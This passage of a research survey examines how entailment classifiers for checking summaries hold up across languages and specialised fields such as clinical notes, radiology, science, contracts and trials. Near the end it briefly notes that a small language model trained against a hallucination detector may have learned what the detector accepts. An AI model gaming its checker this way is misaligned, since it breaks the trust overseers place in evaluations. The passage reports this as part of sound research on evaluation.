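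None of these scores measures direct transfer, which is how well a multilingual classifier trained only on everyday English would do on the Vietnamese clinical pairs. A hospital that downloads such a classifier would be relying on direct transfer.

The health-news set by Ngo and colleagues has 16,185 training pairs and 4,177 test pairs. Students wrote the hypotheses, and journalists and university lecturers reviewed them. The premise and hypothesis may be in different languages. For example, an English sentence about a Texas clinic seeking 250 volunteers for a vaccine trial entails a Vietnamese sentence with the same content. A classifier must handle such pairs to check a summary written in a different language from its source. But these are news sentences, with little of the shorthand found in clinical notes.

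*VLSP 2023 -- LTER* (2024) describes a competition in which systems decided whether passages of Vietnamese law entail a statement. *Pre-trained language models fine-tuned with SVM for legal textual entailment recognition* reports an entry that got 71.94% right with the help of general entailment data. Later, *Improving legal reasoning in LLMs through structured prompting* (2025) reported 97% on Vietnamese legal texts, using a large language model with detailed instructions and no fine-tuning. The model may have seen the competition's statutes or questions in training, so some of the gain could come from memorisation.

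*ViLegalNLI* (Duong, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used large language models to help write a much larger set of 42,012 pairs from Vietnamese statutes, with two labels. Language models given a few worked examples consistently did best, and accuracy depended on how many words the premise and hypothesis shared. Models also had trouble moving from one field of law to another. Since every pair is in Vietnamese, that difficulty comes from the change of field, not the language.

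### Checking summaries in other languages

In 2022 Aharoni and colleagues ran their mT5 classifier over a million BBC articles and summaries in 45 languages. Its entailment training data covered only 13 of the 45, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. The classifier labelled the summary as entailed by the article in 60% of English cases, 69% of Japanese, 36% of Vietnamese and 28% of Punjabi.

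Such low figures could mean that the summaries strayed from the articles or that the classifier was failing. Bilingual raters who read 100 articles per language found only 31% of the BBC's own summaries fully supported, compared with the classifier's average of 41%, so most of the rejections were probably fair. Across summaries from several systems, the classifier's score correlated at 0.36 with the raters' judgements of support, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE. Although this correlation is modest, the classifier was still useful. When Aharoni and colleagues retrained a summariser using only the examples that the classifier accepted, the share of its summaries that raters found fully supported rose from 44% to 52%. All the text was news, so the study did not test medicine or law.

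In a 2026 study, Datta and colleagues evaluated machine-written summaries, in English and Hindi, of English-language Indian court judgments. They ran SummaC on the English summaries and checked what share of the names in each one appeared in the judgment. They applied neither check to the Hindi summaries, which they scored automatically with ROUGE and BERTScore. Both metrics compare a summary with a lawyer's Hindi summary, not with the judgment.

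Their best Hindi system, which had extra pre-training on English and Hindi legal text, scored 26.7 on ROUGE-2, against 22.8 for the same model without it. BERTScore rose only from 74.2 to 75.1. The only direct evidence on consistency comes from one law graduate, who read summaries of ten judgments and rated the two systems 4.2 and 3.8 out of 5. With one rater and ten judgments, that difference is too small to show which system is more consistent.

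The graduate also found that the weaker system had attributed a statement to the Supreme Court, which the judgment never mentions. A name check catches this kind of error in English. In Hindi, the check would first have to match names across two scripts, and the court has more than one Hindi name, including a transliteration of "Supreme Court" and *Uchchatam Nyayalaya*. A multilingual entailment classifier could compare the Hindi sentence with the English judgment directly. mDeBERTa scores 76% on Hindi XNLI, but that test uses everyday pairs with both sentences in Hindi, so its accuracy would probably be lower here.

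### The same claim in eight languages

Large language models have language gaps as well. Ahmad and colleagues asked eight models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, whether 1,500 claims were true. Each claim was written in English and seven other languages. On average, the models misjudged in another language 15.7% of the claims they had judged correctly in English. The smallest models had the widest gaps. Llama-3B had an AUROC of 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing.

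Some of the knowledge that a model seems to lack in other languages is already present in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a claim. Ahmad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-3B's activations, and it separated true Arabic claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.871. They then calculated, for each language, the shift and rotation that best aligned these activations with those for the same claims in English. Applying this correction as the model read new claims raised its own Arabic score to 0.841 without retraining. Across all the models and languages, the correction closed about three-quarters of the gap.

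These models were given no source text, so the test measures their knowledge rather than their ability to check a summary. The result still matters for specialised checks, which depend on background knowledge such as the normal range of a blood test. Translation errors may also contribute to the gap, since the claims came from an existing multilingual collection.

*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a test closer to a consistency check, in which models compared a reference text with an altered version and named the type of error. The models did best in English and worst in Hindi. The human annotators also agreed with each other less in Hindi (a kappa of 0.74, against 0.83 in English), so some of the drop may come from less reliable labels.

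### Language or domain?

None of these studies separates the loss due to language from the loss due to domain. Doing so takes one classifier, left unchanged, and four sets of pairs. For mDeBERTa trained on English pairs, two of the four scores already exist:

| | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday text | 88.2% (XNLI) | 78.1% (XNLI) |
| Clinical text | *c* (MedNLI) | *d* (ViMedNLI) |

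Vietnamese costs 10.1 points on everyday text. The extra cost of Vietnamese on clinical text is then

$$\text{extra loss} = (c - d) - 10.1$$

If *c* were 65% and *d* were 55%, the extra loss would be about zero, and the two losses would add up. If *d* were 45%, the loss from Vietnamese would be about 10 points larger on clinical notes than on everyday text, and neither a general multilingual classifier nor an English clinical one would reliably predict the result. If switching to Vietnamese changed whether the classifier was right on a quarter of the pairs, the margin of error on the extra loss would be about three points.

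The test needs no new labels. The English clinical pairs do need the same spelling corrections and expanded abbreviations as the Vietnamese ones, or the tidier Vietnamese will hide part of the loss. The pairs also can't fairly test translating text into English before checking it, because they were originally in English. That would require notes that doctors wrote in Vietnamese. *ViNLI*, a set of more than 30,000 pairs from Vietnamese online news, could then replace XNLI for everyday text.

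In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 25 documents from each of six domains, including news and medical research, and translated them into Chinese. People then judged whether each sentence of the machine-written summaries in both languages was faithful to its source. Running one multilingual classifier on the news and medical summaries would test it on both kinds of text in both languages.

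The summaries differ between the languages, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most faithful summariser in both, scored 89.4% for faithfulness in English and 82.7% in Chinese. A comparison should therefore use balanced accuracy or AUROC. The medical labels are also less certain. Annotators' agreement on them was 0.46 (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.67 for news.

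## How are entailment datasets for a single field built, and what are they worth?

Researchers build entailment datasets for a single field in three main ways. They ask experts to write hypotheses, apply labelling rules to sentences from real documents, or get labels from published text by using the authors' connecting words or corrupting correct statements. A classifier trained on one of these datasets usually does well on similar text but can do badly on a neighbouring specialism. Its "entailment" label also often means something other than "supported by the source".

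### Experts write the hypotheses

MedNLI copies the procedure behind SNLI, with doctors in place of crowdworkers and single sentences from patients' medical histories in place of photo captions. Romanov and Shivade gave the clinicians a sample premise, "Patient has type II diabetes", and three sample hypotheses:

- "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" (definitely true)
- "Patient has hypertension" (might be true)
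- "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications" (definitely false)

Four clinicians worked through 4,683 premises in six weeks and produced 14,049 pairs. MNLI is about 30 times larger, but doctors' time is expensive, and privacy rules keep hospital records off crowdsourcing sites.

The kappa of 0.78 for agreement between doctors comes from a pilot study in which two radiologists wrote 552 pairs and each labelled the other's. Two medical residents joined them to write the full MedNLI dataset, but Romanov and Shivade had no time or money to have a second doctor label each pair. Most labels therefore record only what the hypothesis writer intended.

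### Rules label the sentences

Miura and colleagues needed a classifier for chest X-ray reports and found that one trained on MedNLI worked badly on them. They built a radiology dataset, RadNLI, whose training labels come from weak supervision. A program samples two sentences from a large collection of reports and picks out the terms for body parts and findings in each. It then checks the pair against six rules:

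| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Entailment | The sentences are similar, and every term in the hypothesis is also in the premise. |
| Neutral | The sentences are similar, but the hypothesis adds terms that the premise lacks. |
| Neutral | The terms are the same, but a modifier is reversed, such as "left" and "right". |
| Neutral | Both sentences have the same types of term, but no term in common. |
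| Neutral | The terms are the same, but the sentences describe them with words from different groups, such as "normal" and "unchanged". |
| Contradiction | All the terms in one sentence are also in the other, and one sentence is negated. |

"Similar" means a BERTScore of at least 0.7. For the entailment and neutral rules, either both sentences must be negated or neither.

One pair has the premise "There is no pulmonary edema or definite consolidation" and the hypothesis "There is no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pulmonary edema". Both sentences are negated and their wording is similar. The hypothesis contains all the premise's terms but adds "pleural effusion", or fluid around the lungs. The premise doesn't mention this, so the pair is correctly labelled neutral.

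The entailment rule is less reliable. One of its matches has the premise "The heart is mildly enlarged" and the hypothesis "The heart appears again mild-to-moderately enlarged". Both sentences contain "heart" and "enlarged", so the rule labels the pair as entailment. But the premise doesn't support "moderately" or "again", which refers to an earlier image. A classifier trained on many such pairs may learn to accept summaries that exaggerate a finding.

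The program produced 6,000 pairs, with 2,000 for each label. Miura and colleagues added them to MedNLI's training pairs and tested the result on 480 radiology pairs that a medical expert and a language-processing expert had labelled by hand. The scores are averages of five runs:

| Training pairs | Accuracy on radiology pairs | Accuracy on MedNLI |
|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| MedNLI and the 6,000 radiology pairs | 77.8% | 79.8% |

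Training on the radiology pairs raised the model's score on radiology by 24.5 points and lowered its score on MedNLI by about one. So "medical" is too broad to count as one domain, even when the texts come from the same Boston hospital, as the notes behind MedNLI and the X-ray reports do. The model, a version of BERT, had extra pre-training on radiology reports, so it had seen the vocabulary, but it apparently still lacked practice in judging what follows from a radiologist's sentence. For example, a heart outline that is "unchanged" since the last image may not be normal.

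The 53.3% probably exaggerates the problem because of how Miura and colleagues chose the test pairs. They used another BERT model trained on MedNLI to select pairs, with equal numbers predicted to be entailment, neutral and contradiction. Most randomly chosen pairs are neutral, so the selected pairs are likely to include many that the model wrongly labelled as entailments or contradictions. The classifier being tested would tend to make the same mistakes.

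Doctors wrote MedNLI's hypotheses for the dataset, and these average about six tokens, whereas both sentences in a radiology pair come from real reports. It is unclear from the experiment how much of the gap is due to this difference rather than to subject matter.

### Authors' own connecting words

Scientists often state how one sentence relates to the last by starting it with "However" or "Therefore". *MSciNLI* uses these phrases to label sentence pairs, a method that the SciNLI dataset introduced in 2022. A program finds neighbouring sentences in research papers where the second begins with such a phrase, labels the pair accordingly, and deletes the phrase so that a classifier can't use it to identify the label.

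The scheme has four labels. "Contrasting" covers phrases such as "However", and "reasoning" covers "Therefore" and "Thus". "Entailment" covers phrases such as "That is", where the second sentence restates the first or makes it more specific. For "neutral", the program pairs sentences from different places in the same paper. SciNLI has 107,412 pairs from papers on computational linguistics, and MSciNLI has 132,320 pairs from papers on hardware, networks, software engineering, security and machine learning.

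Nobody checked the training labels by hand. For MSciNLI's test and development sets, three experts labelled 6,992 pairs, and the dataset includes only the 88% on which their majority label matched the one implied by the connecting phrase.

*MSciNLI* reports that RoBERTa models trained on one field of computing did only slightly worse on another field than models trained in that field. The average gap was 1.5 points of F1, and individual results ranged from a gain of 0.1 to a loss of 2.9.

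Computing fields are close neighbours, so Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025), in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, went further afield. Their test set, MisMatched, has 2,700 pairs from psychology, engineering and public health, labelled in the same way and checked by annotators with a background in each field. It has no training pairs, so models have to learn from the computing datasets. Shaik and colleagues compared RoBERTa with SciBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on scientific papers. The scores are macro-F1, for which guessing gives about 25%:

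| Model | Training pairs | Test set from the same source | MisMatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | SciNLI | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| RoBERTa | MSciNLI | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| RoBERTa | both | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| SciBERT | SciNLI | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| SciBERT | MSciNLI | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| SciBERT | both | 77.4% | 78.2% |

RoBERTa lost 2.8 points outside computing when trained on computational linguistics alone, and less than one point when trained on all six computing fields. SciBERT lost almost nothing, and twice scored slightly higher outside computing.

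### Why the drop varies so much

Scores fell by about 25 points in moving from medical histories to radiology, but by at most three from computer science to psychology. Distance between subjects can't explain the gap, since psychology seems at least as far from computer science as radiology is from the rest of medicine.

A better explanation is how much else changes besides the subject. In the scientific datasets, the style of writing and the method of labelling stay the same from field to field. One pair in MisMatched, from a paper on green building standards, ends with the statement that the effect on construction waste "has not been explored", which suggests a contrast in any field. Between MedNLI and the radiology data, the type of document and the way of making pairs also change. Moving from everyday English to MedNLI, which lowered scores by 21 to 29 points, changes both of these and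 the vocabulary.

Training data also matters. SciBERT was pre-trained on papers from many fields, and the broader training set reduced RoBERTa's losses. However, extra pre-training on radiology reports didn't prevent BERT's large loss, so pre-training seems to help most when the labelled pairs already resemble the test data.

The scientific tests may also understate the drop, because both MSciNLI and MisMatched discard pairs on which the experts disagreed with the connecting phrase (about one in seven for MisMatched). These are probably the harder cases, and may be the ones where habits differ most between fields.

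### Corrupted conclusions

Datasets made from published text have plenty of true statements but few false ones. *BioNLI* (Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian, 2022) creates false ones by altering the conclusions of biomedical abstracts. It uses abstracts that end with a conclusion about how one protein or chemical affects another. The three to 15 sentences before the conclusion are the premise, and the original conclusion is a hypothesis labelled as entailed, which gives 13,489 entailed pairs.

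They then made about 27,000 false conclusions in nine ways. Seven are simple edits, such as changing a number or swapping the two substances. In the other two, a language model writes a new conclusion that is meant to be wrong. The table shows what share of some types a classifier caught after fine-tuning. The classifier was BioLinkBERT, a model pre-trained on biomedical articles, and one version of it never saw the abstract:

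| Change to the conclusion | Caught with the abstract | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| The two substances swap roles | 97% | 91% |
| A substance from outside the abstract replaces one of them | 99% | 64% |
| The verb is negated | 86% | 82% |
| A number changes | 81% | 54% |
| A word is reversed, such as "increase" to "decrease" | 59% | 48% |
| A language model writes a new conclusion | 56–57% | 33–53% |

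The high score for swapped roles is misleading because BioNLI marks which substance acts on the other, and the swap leaves these marks in odd places, so the classifier can spot the error without using the abstract. The low score for reversed words is more worrying, because whether a drug raises or lowers something is often the main point of a paper. The classifier missed about 40% of these errors despite training on hundreds of examples.

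Bastan and colleagues also grouped each true conclusion with all its false versions. The classifier misjudged at least one member of every group.

Some labels are wrong. Two graduate students in biomedicine checked 50 of the conclusions that language models wrote and confirmed that 86% were false, so about one in seven may follow from the abstract. Scientists also sometimes conclude more than their abstracts show, so some of the "entailed" pairs are probably wrong too.

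### Contracts, clinical trials and finance

*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) uses whole contracts as premises. It pairs each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 hypotheses, such as that the receiving party may share some confidential information with its employees, for a total of 10,319 pairs. Annotators labelled each pair "entailed", "contradicted" or "not mentioned" and marked the passages that justify the label. One computational linguist made the final decisions, with help from two crowdworkers on many of the contracts. Paralegals reviewed the hypotheses.

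The best classifier got 89% of the labels right, against 67% for always choosing the most common label for each hypothesis. But its F1 was 0.86 for entailment and only 0.41 for contradiction, which is rarer. Exceptions caused many errors. For example, a clause may forbid disclosure "to any person or entity, except its employees or partners", which reverses the ban for employees. In cases where a hypothesis had its less common label, Koreeda and Manning found that accuracy fell from 77% to 40% when the clause contained an exception, and from 72% to zero when the exception was elsewhere in the contract, though there were few such cases.

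The fixed hypotheses also limit what a model can learn from the dataset. When Koreeda and Manning replaced each hypothesis with a meaningless symbol, the accuracy of their larger BERT model fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. So the classifier had mostly learned to answer 17 separate questions about confidentiality agreements. This is useful to a company that reviews hundreds of these agreements, but it is little help in checking a new claim in a summary.

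Clinical trial reports require more arithmetic. *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,400 statements about breast cancer trials, each with a section of one or two trial reports as its premise. A typical statement might compare side effects in two groups of patients, which means adding up several rows of a table. Four experts, one of whom did most of the work, wrote true statements and then rewrote them to be false. This took about 260 hours, or six and a half minutes per statement.

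None of the models that Jullien and colleagues tested got more than 64.2% of the answers right, when guessing would get 50%. BioBERT had an F1 of 0.96 on the training statements and 0.64 on the test statements. It had evidently memorised the 1,700 training examples without learning how to solve new ones. It did worse on statements that involve numbers or comparisons (0.59) than on the rest (0.69).

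Financial claims can also require calculation. If a company's revenue rises from 200 million to 240 million dollars and its profit from 30 million to 31 million, its accounts entail that its profit margin fell from 15% to 12.9%, even though both figures rose. ContractNLI includes agreements from company filings with the US securities regulator, but its hypotheses concern confidentiality and don't test this kind of reasoning. The results on clinical trials are a closer guide, and they suggest that a financial dataset would need many examples with calculations.

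The datasets differ greatly in length and in what their labels mean:

| Dataset | Size | Premise | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 14,049 pairs | one sentence, 20 tokens on average | definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the patient |
| RadNLI | 6,000 pairs labelled by rule, 960 by hand | one sentence | entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| SciNLI and MSciNLI | 239,732 pairs | one sentence, about 27 words | entailment, reasoning, contrasting, neutral |
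| MisMatched | 2,700 pairs | one sentence, about 27 words | the same four |
| BioNLI | about 40,000 pairs | 3 to 15 sentences | entailed or not |
| NLI4CT | 2,400 statements | part of one or two trial reports, 230 tokens on average | entailment, contradiction |
| ContractNLI | 607 contracts, 17 hypotheses each | a whole contract, 2,254 tokens on average | entailed, contradicted, not mentioned |

### Clues in the hypothesis

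Romanov and Shivade's text classifier reached its F1 of 61.9 on MedNLI without seeing a single premise. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, worked out which habits of the clinicians gave the labels away:

- For a true statement, they often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "clindamycin" with "antibiotic". About 45% of the pairs that fit this pattern are entailments.
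- For a possibly true statement, they often named a plausible cause or a common condition, such as smoking or obesity. About 58% of the pairs with a plausible cause are neutral.
- For a false statement, they often wrote that the patient was well, for example that the heart rhythm was normal. About 84% of the pairs that fit this pattern are contradictions.

These habits match the clinicians' instructions, which included three sample hypotheses that use a general term, a common condition and a normal result. Herlihy and Rudinger suspect that examples in the instructions reinforce these habits.

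The third habit gives the strongest clue because the premises come from intensive care patients, who are rarely well. But real summaries often report normal findings correctly. A classifier trained on MedNLI may reject a true statement such as "normal heart rhythm" because statements with that wording were usually labelled as contradictions in its training data.

Herlihy and Rudinger also identified the pairs that are easy to guess by training 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data and setting aside the pairs that most of them got right. On the remaining pairs, the classifier without premises had an F1 of 0.40, only slightly above the 0.37 from always choosing the most common label. They published the list of easy and difficult pairs, so anyone who tests a classifier on MedNLI can also report its score on the difficult ones.

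Datasets built in other ways also contain clues to the label. On NLI4CT, a BERT model given only the statements got 60.6% right, while the same model given the trial reports as well got 55.0%. On MisMatched, RoBERTa and SciBERT reached 55% and 57% from the second sentence alone, compared with 78% from both sentences. Guessing would give about 25%, so the second sentence must reveal a good deal about the label, although Shaik and colleagues conclude from the large drop that their dataset has no such artefacts.

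### What "entailment" means in each dataset

The clinicians who worked on MedNLI were told to use their medical knowledge and common sense, so its entailments include conclusions that a doctor would draw. In one example, the premise that a patient "was not able to speak, but appeared to comprehend well" is labelled as entailing that the patient had aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain damage. But an intensive care patient may be unable to speak because of a breathing tube. A summary of such a note that mentioned aphasia would contain an invented diagnosis, and a classifier trained on MedNLI might judge it consistent.

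The scientific labels fit a consistency check even less well, because they count a pair as "entailment" even when the second sentence adds detail. In a psychology example from MisMatched, the first sentence links binge eating disorder in one or both parents to their children's emotional and behavioural development. The second says that a diagnosis in both parents had a direct effect on infants' emotional problems. The pair is labelled entailment because the second sentence originally began with "Particularly". If a summary made the second claim and the source contained only the first, a consistency check should flag it.

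ContractNLI's labels are the easiest to convert, since "contradicted" and "not mentioned" both mean that the contract doesn't support the claim. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, converted them similarly to "supported" and "unsupported", but it also replaced the whole contract with short excerpts and took many of its unsupported examples from passages about other topics. Such examples are easy to reject, so a good score on this version doesn't show that a model can find a misplaced exception in a long contract.

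Most of the other datasets share MNLI's problem of short premises. MedNLI's premises average 20 tokens, while the hospital notes in the database they come from average about 320. FactEHR is closer to real use because its premises come from full clinical notes.

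## Does retraining a classifier on the domain repair it?

Retraining on labelled pairs from a field recovers much of the lost accuracy if the pairs resemble the texts the classifier will check. It works best with a model already trained on a large amount of the field's unlabelled text. Even then, retrained classifiers can miss many errors. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

Developers have four main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

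- Fine-tune a general classifier on labelled pairs from the field. This takes little computing, but experts have to label the pairs.
- Fine-tune a model that has had domain pre-training. This costs no more if someone has published such a model, but making one takes days on expensive hardware.
- Add a terminology, meaning a database of the field's concepts and the links between them. Software has to match words to concepts, and the classifier still needs labelled pairs.
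- Have a large language model write the training pairs. This saves the experts' time, but it usually takes hundreds of thousands of pairs.

### Learning the task on everyday pairs first

Expert labels are scarce, so developers often train a classifier on SNLI or MNLI and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples from the field, a method usually called sequential transfer. Romanov and Shivade tried it in 2018, along with a variant that gives the model separate final layers for everyday and clinical pairs. They also tried word vectors learned from hospital notes and two ways of using the clinical terminology SNOMED-CT.

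The table shows how many points each method added to models trained on MedNLI alone, which scored between 70.2% and 73.5%.

| Method | BOW | InferSent | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday pairs first (best result) | +2.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Word vectors from hospital notes | +1.1 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Word vectors from Wikipedia, then hospital notes | +0.1 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| Attention guided by SNOMED-CT | not reported | +0.3 | 0.0 |
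| Word vectors adjusted to SNOMED-CT | −1.7 | −2.0 | −2.7 |

Entailment pairs from everyday text added little once a model had 11,232 clinical pairs to learn from. Plain sequential transfer lowered ESIM's accuracy with all six sources of everyday text. But a year later, Nam and colleagues found that general entailment data helped a pre-trained biomedical model on MedNLI.

For word vectors, the type of training text seems to matter more than the amount. Vectors trained on 0.8 billion tokens of hospital notes helped more than vectors trained on 2.3 billion tokens of biomedical abstracts, which added at most 0.6 points. But the notes came from the same database as MedNLI's premises, so they matched the test unusually closely.

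Training on everyday text helps much more when the field has few labelled examples. *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) measured this on SciFact, a set of short biomedical claims to check against research abstracts. The model had no biomedical pre-training. Some versions were trained on FEVER, a collection of about 130,000 claims to check against Wikipedia, before being fine-tuned on SciFact.

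Other versions also learned from scientific examples that Wadden and colleagues labelled by rules. For instance, the title "Vitamin B6 supplementation increases immune responses in critically ill patients" became a claim that the paper's abstract supports. The table gives the F1 for finding abstracts that support or refute each claim:

| SciFact claims used in training | SciFact only | FEVER first | FEVER and rule-labelled science first |
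|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 23.9 | 46.7 |
| 45 | 24.2 | 54.5 | 63.3 |
| 1,109 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 72.5 |

With 45 claims and both kinds of earlier training, the model did as well as with all 1,109 claims and no earlier training, so earlier training can replace a lot of expert labelling. Training on the rule-labelled scientific text helped less consistently on two sets of COVID-19 claims. It helped a lot when the model had no labelled claims from the target set, but with 45 claims it raised the score by 1.3 points on one set and lowered it by 4.7 on the other.

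These scores also reflect mistakes in finding the right abstract. When Wadden and colleagues supplied the abstracts, the fully trained model reached an F1 of 80.9. A second human annotator, scored against the first, reached 89.1.

### Starting from a model trained on the field's text

*CharacterBERT*'s tests on MedNLI, in which medical pre-training added 6.6 points to an ordinary BERT, used fairly small models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) repeated the comparison with larger ones, fine-tuning each on MedNLI's training pairs:

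| Model | Parameters | Pre-training text | Accuracy on MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 345 million | general | 85.2% |
| GatorTron | 345 million | mostly clinical notes | 88.3% |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | biomedical articles and clinical notes | 90.0% |
| T5-Large | 770 million | almost all general | 84.9% |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | clinical notes | 87.2% |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | almost all general | 86.9% |

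The models with clinical pre-training were 2 to 5 points more accurate than general models of the same size. BioClinRoBERTa made about a third fewer errors than RoBERTa, and Clinical-T5-Large matched a general model four times its size.

All three clinical models were trained on notes from MIMIC-III, which is also the source of MedNLI's premises, so the gains may be smaller on another hospital's notes.

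Domain pre-training also reduces the number of labels needed. GatorTron and BioClinRoBERTa, fine-tuned on only 1% of MedNLI's training pairs (about 112), did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt. But GPT-3 is out of date, and newer large language models do far better on MedNLI without any fine-tuning.

Whether it is worth pre-training a new model depends on how much text it will process. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* uses two standard estimates of computing cost, for a model with P parameters and T tokens of text:

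$$C_{\text{training}} = 6PT, \qquad C_{\text{use}} = 2PT$$

Pre-training Clinical-T5-Large on 38 billion tokens takes 6 × 0.77 billion × 38 billion, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Using it instead of T5-XL saves 2 × (3 − 0.77) billion, or about 4.5 billion operations per token, so the savings equal the pre-training compute after roughly 40 billion tokens. The University of Florida's hospital system records about 15 billion tokens a year, so checking every new note once would take more than two and a half years to save that much compute.

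Newer models make this choice easier in medicine. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT, a recent general model, further on biomedical and clinical text. The phase that combined both kinds of text used 160.5 billion tokens, counting repeated passes. On eight Nvidia H100 processors, all the training took four days for the smaller version and eight for the larger one. Anyone can download the result, which accepts 8,192 tokens at once, against 512 for BERT, so it can compare a claim with an entire clinical note.

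Sounack and colleagues tested their model on five tasks, none of which was entailment. A MedNLI score would also be hard to interpret, because they included MedNLI's text in the pre-training data.

The benefits of domain pre-training vary by task. In *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025), a model pre-trained on the domain raised the F1 for picking out medical terms from 0.517 to 0.766, but the AUROC for classifying health records only from 0.968 to 0.977. Finding terms is much simpler than judging what follows from them, so the larger gain may not carry over to entailment.

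### Four configurations on scientific claims

In 2026, Chundru and Biswas compared several of these options on the same claims. They started with everyday text from HaluEval, the collection in which ChatGPT inserted errors into half of the responses. A DeBERTa classifier trained on MNLI got 50.0% of the verdicts right, the same as guessing.

Specialised vocabulary can't explain that result, because HaluEval is a general collection. The classifier's AUROC of 0.65 shows that its scores carried some information, so a better threshold would have helped. But judging a chatbot's reply against a passage also differs from judging an MNLI sentence pair.

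Fine-tuning on 21,000 HaluEval examples raised accuracy to 91.3%. Chundru and Biswas then ran the model 20 times on each example, switching off random parts of the model each time, and averaged the scores, which raised accuracy to 93.2%.

Some of this skill came from recognising patterns in ChatGPT's output. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.82 when the source text was deleted from the test examples. F1 barely changed on answers to questions (0.97 to 0.96), but fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries, where the detector depended much more on the source.

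Chundru and Biswas next evaluated the detector using 693 SciFact claim-abstract pairs in which the abstract supported or contradicted the claim. They used 484 pairs for training, 103 for adjusting settings and 106 for testing. The last two columns below are not in their paper. They follow from its published accuracy and F1, which imply that 37 test claims were false and 69 were true.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy | F1 for "false" | AUROC | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged |
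|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | HaluEval | 34.9% | 0.517 | 0.515 | 37 of 37 | 69 of 69 |
| DeBERTa | SciFact | 60.4% | 0.488 | 0.582 | 20 of 37 | 25 of 69 |
| DeBERTa | HaluEval, then SciFact | 47.2% | 0.533 | 0.610 | 32 of 37 | 51 of 69 |
| PubMedBERT | SciFact | 76.4% | 0.627 | 0.808 | 21 of 37 | 9 of 69 |

The detector with no SciFact training performed like a program that calls every claim false. Such a program gets 37 of 106 right, which is 34.9%. It catches all 37 false claims and wrongly flags 69 true ones, so its F1 is

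$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 37}{2 \times 37 + 69} = \frac{74}{143} = 0.517$$

Both numbers match the published scores. An F1 of 0.517 looks like modest skill, but here it reflects none.

DeBERTa fine-tuned on SciFact has a lower F1 than the program that always answers "false", and its accuracy is below the 65.1% from always answering "true". Training on HaluEval first raised the F1 to 0.533, barely above that of always answering "false", and the model still flagged 51 of the 69 true claims as false. Only PubMedBERT, which was pre-trained on biomedical text, beat both constant answers, and it still missed 16 of the 37 false claims.

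Chundru and Biswas conclude that the pre-training text matters more than the fine-tuning data. With 484 labelled pairs, the gap between PubMedBERT and DeBERTa is probably too large to be due to chance, although the test set is small. But they didn't try MNLI or FEVER as a first step before SciFact. HaluEval may be unusually poor preparation for SciFact, because a detector can learn patterns in ChatGPT's writing from it, whereas people wrote SciFact's false claims. Wadden and colleagues' gain from FEVER suggests that a better choice of everyday data would have narrowed the gap.

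HaluEval was also used to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to prefer accurate answers. After this training, the detector flagged 37.7% of the model's answers, down from 85.5%. Since the detector had been trained on the same dataset, some of that drop may be the language model learning what the detector accepts.

### Adding a medical terminology

A medical terminology database should help with pairs such as "History of CVA" and "patient has history of stroke", because it lists CVA (cerebrovascular accident) and stroke as the same concept. The largest such database is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. It combines 190 vocabularies, including SNOMED-CT, and covers about 3.5 million concepts.

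One of the two ways Romanov and Shivade used SNOMED-CT was retrofitting, which moves the vectors of linked concepts closer together before training. It made all three models worse, partly because it uses only direct links, while most MedNLI pairs require following several. However, retrofitting with an everyday lexicon also lowered accuracy on MNLI's fiction pairs, so the medical data isn't the only cause. Moving related words together may blur distinctions that entailment depends on. For example, pneumonia is a lung disease, but a patient with a lung disease need not have pneumonia.

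Their other method, knowledge-directed attention, can use links of any length. It guides which words the model compares, so that "lung" in a hypothesis receives more weight when the premise mentions pneumonia. The gain was at most 0.3 points, or about four of the 1,422 test pairs.

Sharma, Santra and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Medical NLI using Knowledge Graphs*, gained somewhat more from UMLS. They extracted the 7,496 concepts that appear in MedNLI, learned a vector for each from its links, and attached these to the ordinary word vectors. They also marked concepts that the text negates, such as "pain" in "no signs of pain".

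| Word vectors | Without UMLS | With UMLS and negation markers |
|---|---|---|
| fastText (general) | 68.7% | 73.7% |
| GloVe (general) | 73.1% | 74.5% |
| BioELMo (biomedical) | 78.2% | 79.0% |

The gain shrinks as the starting vectors improve, presumably because a model trained on medical text has already learned many of the facts in the database. Sharma and colleagues also quote 81.7% for BioBERT, which uses no terminology.

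Little has changed since. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies that supplied UMLS to language models, mostly for answering medical exam questions, and found that the gains were usually modest. The tests don't cover entailment, but in both tasks the software must first match words in the text to concepts in the database.

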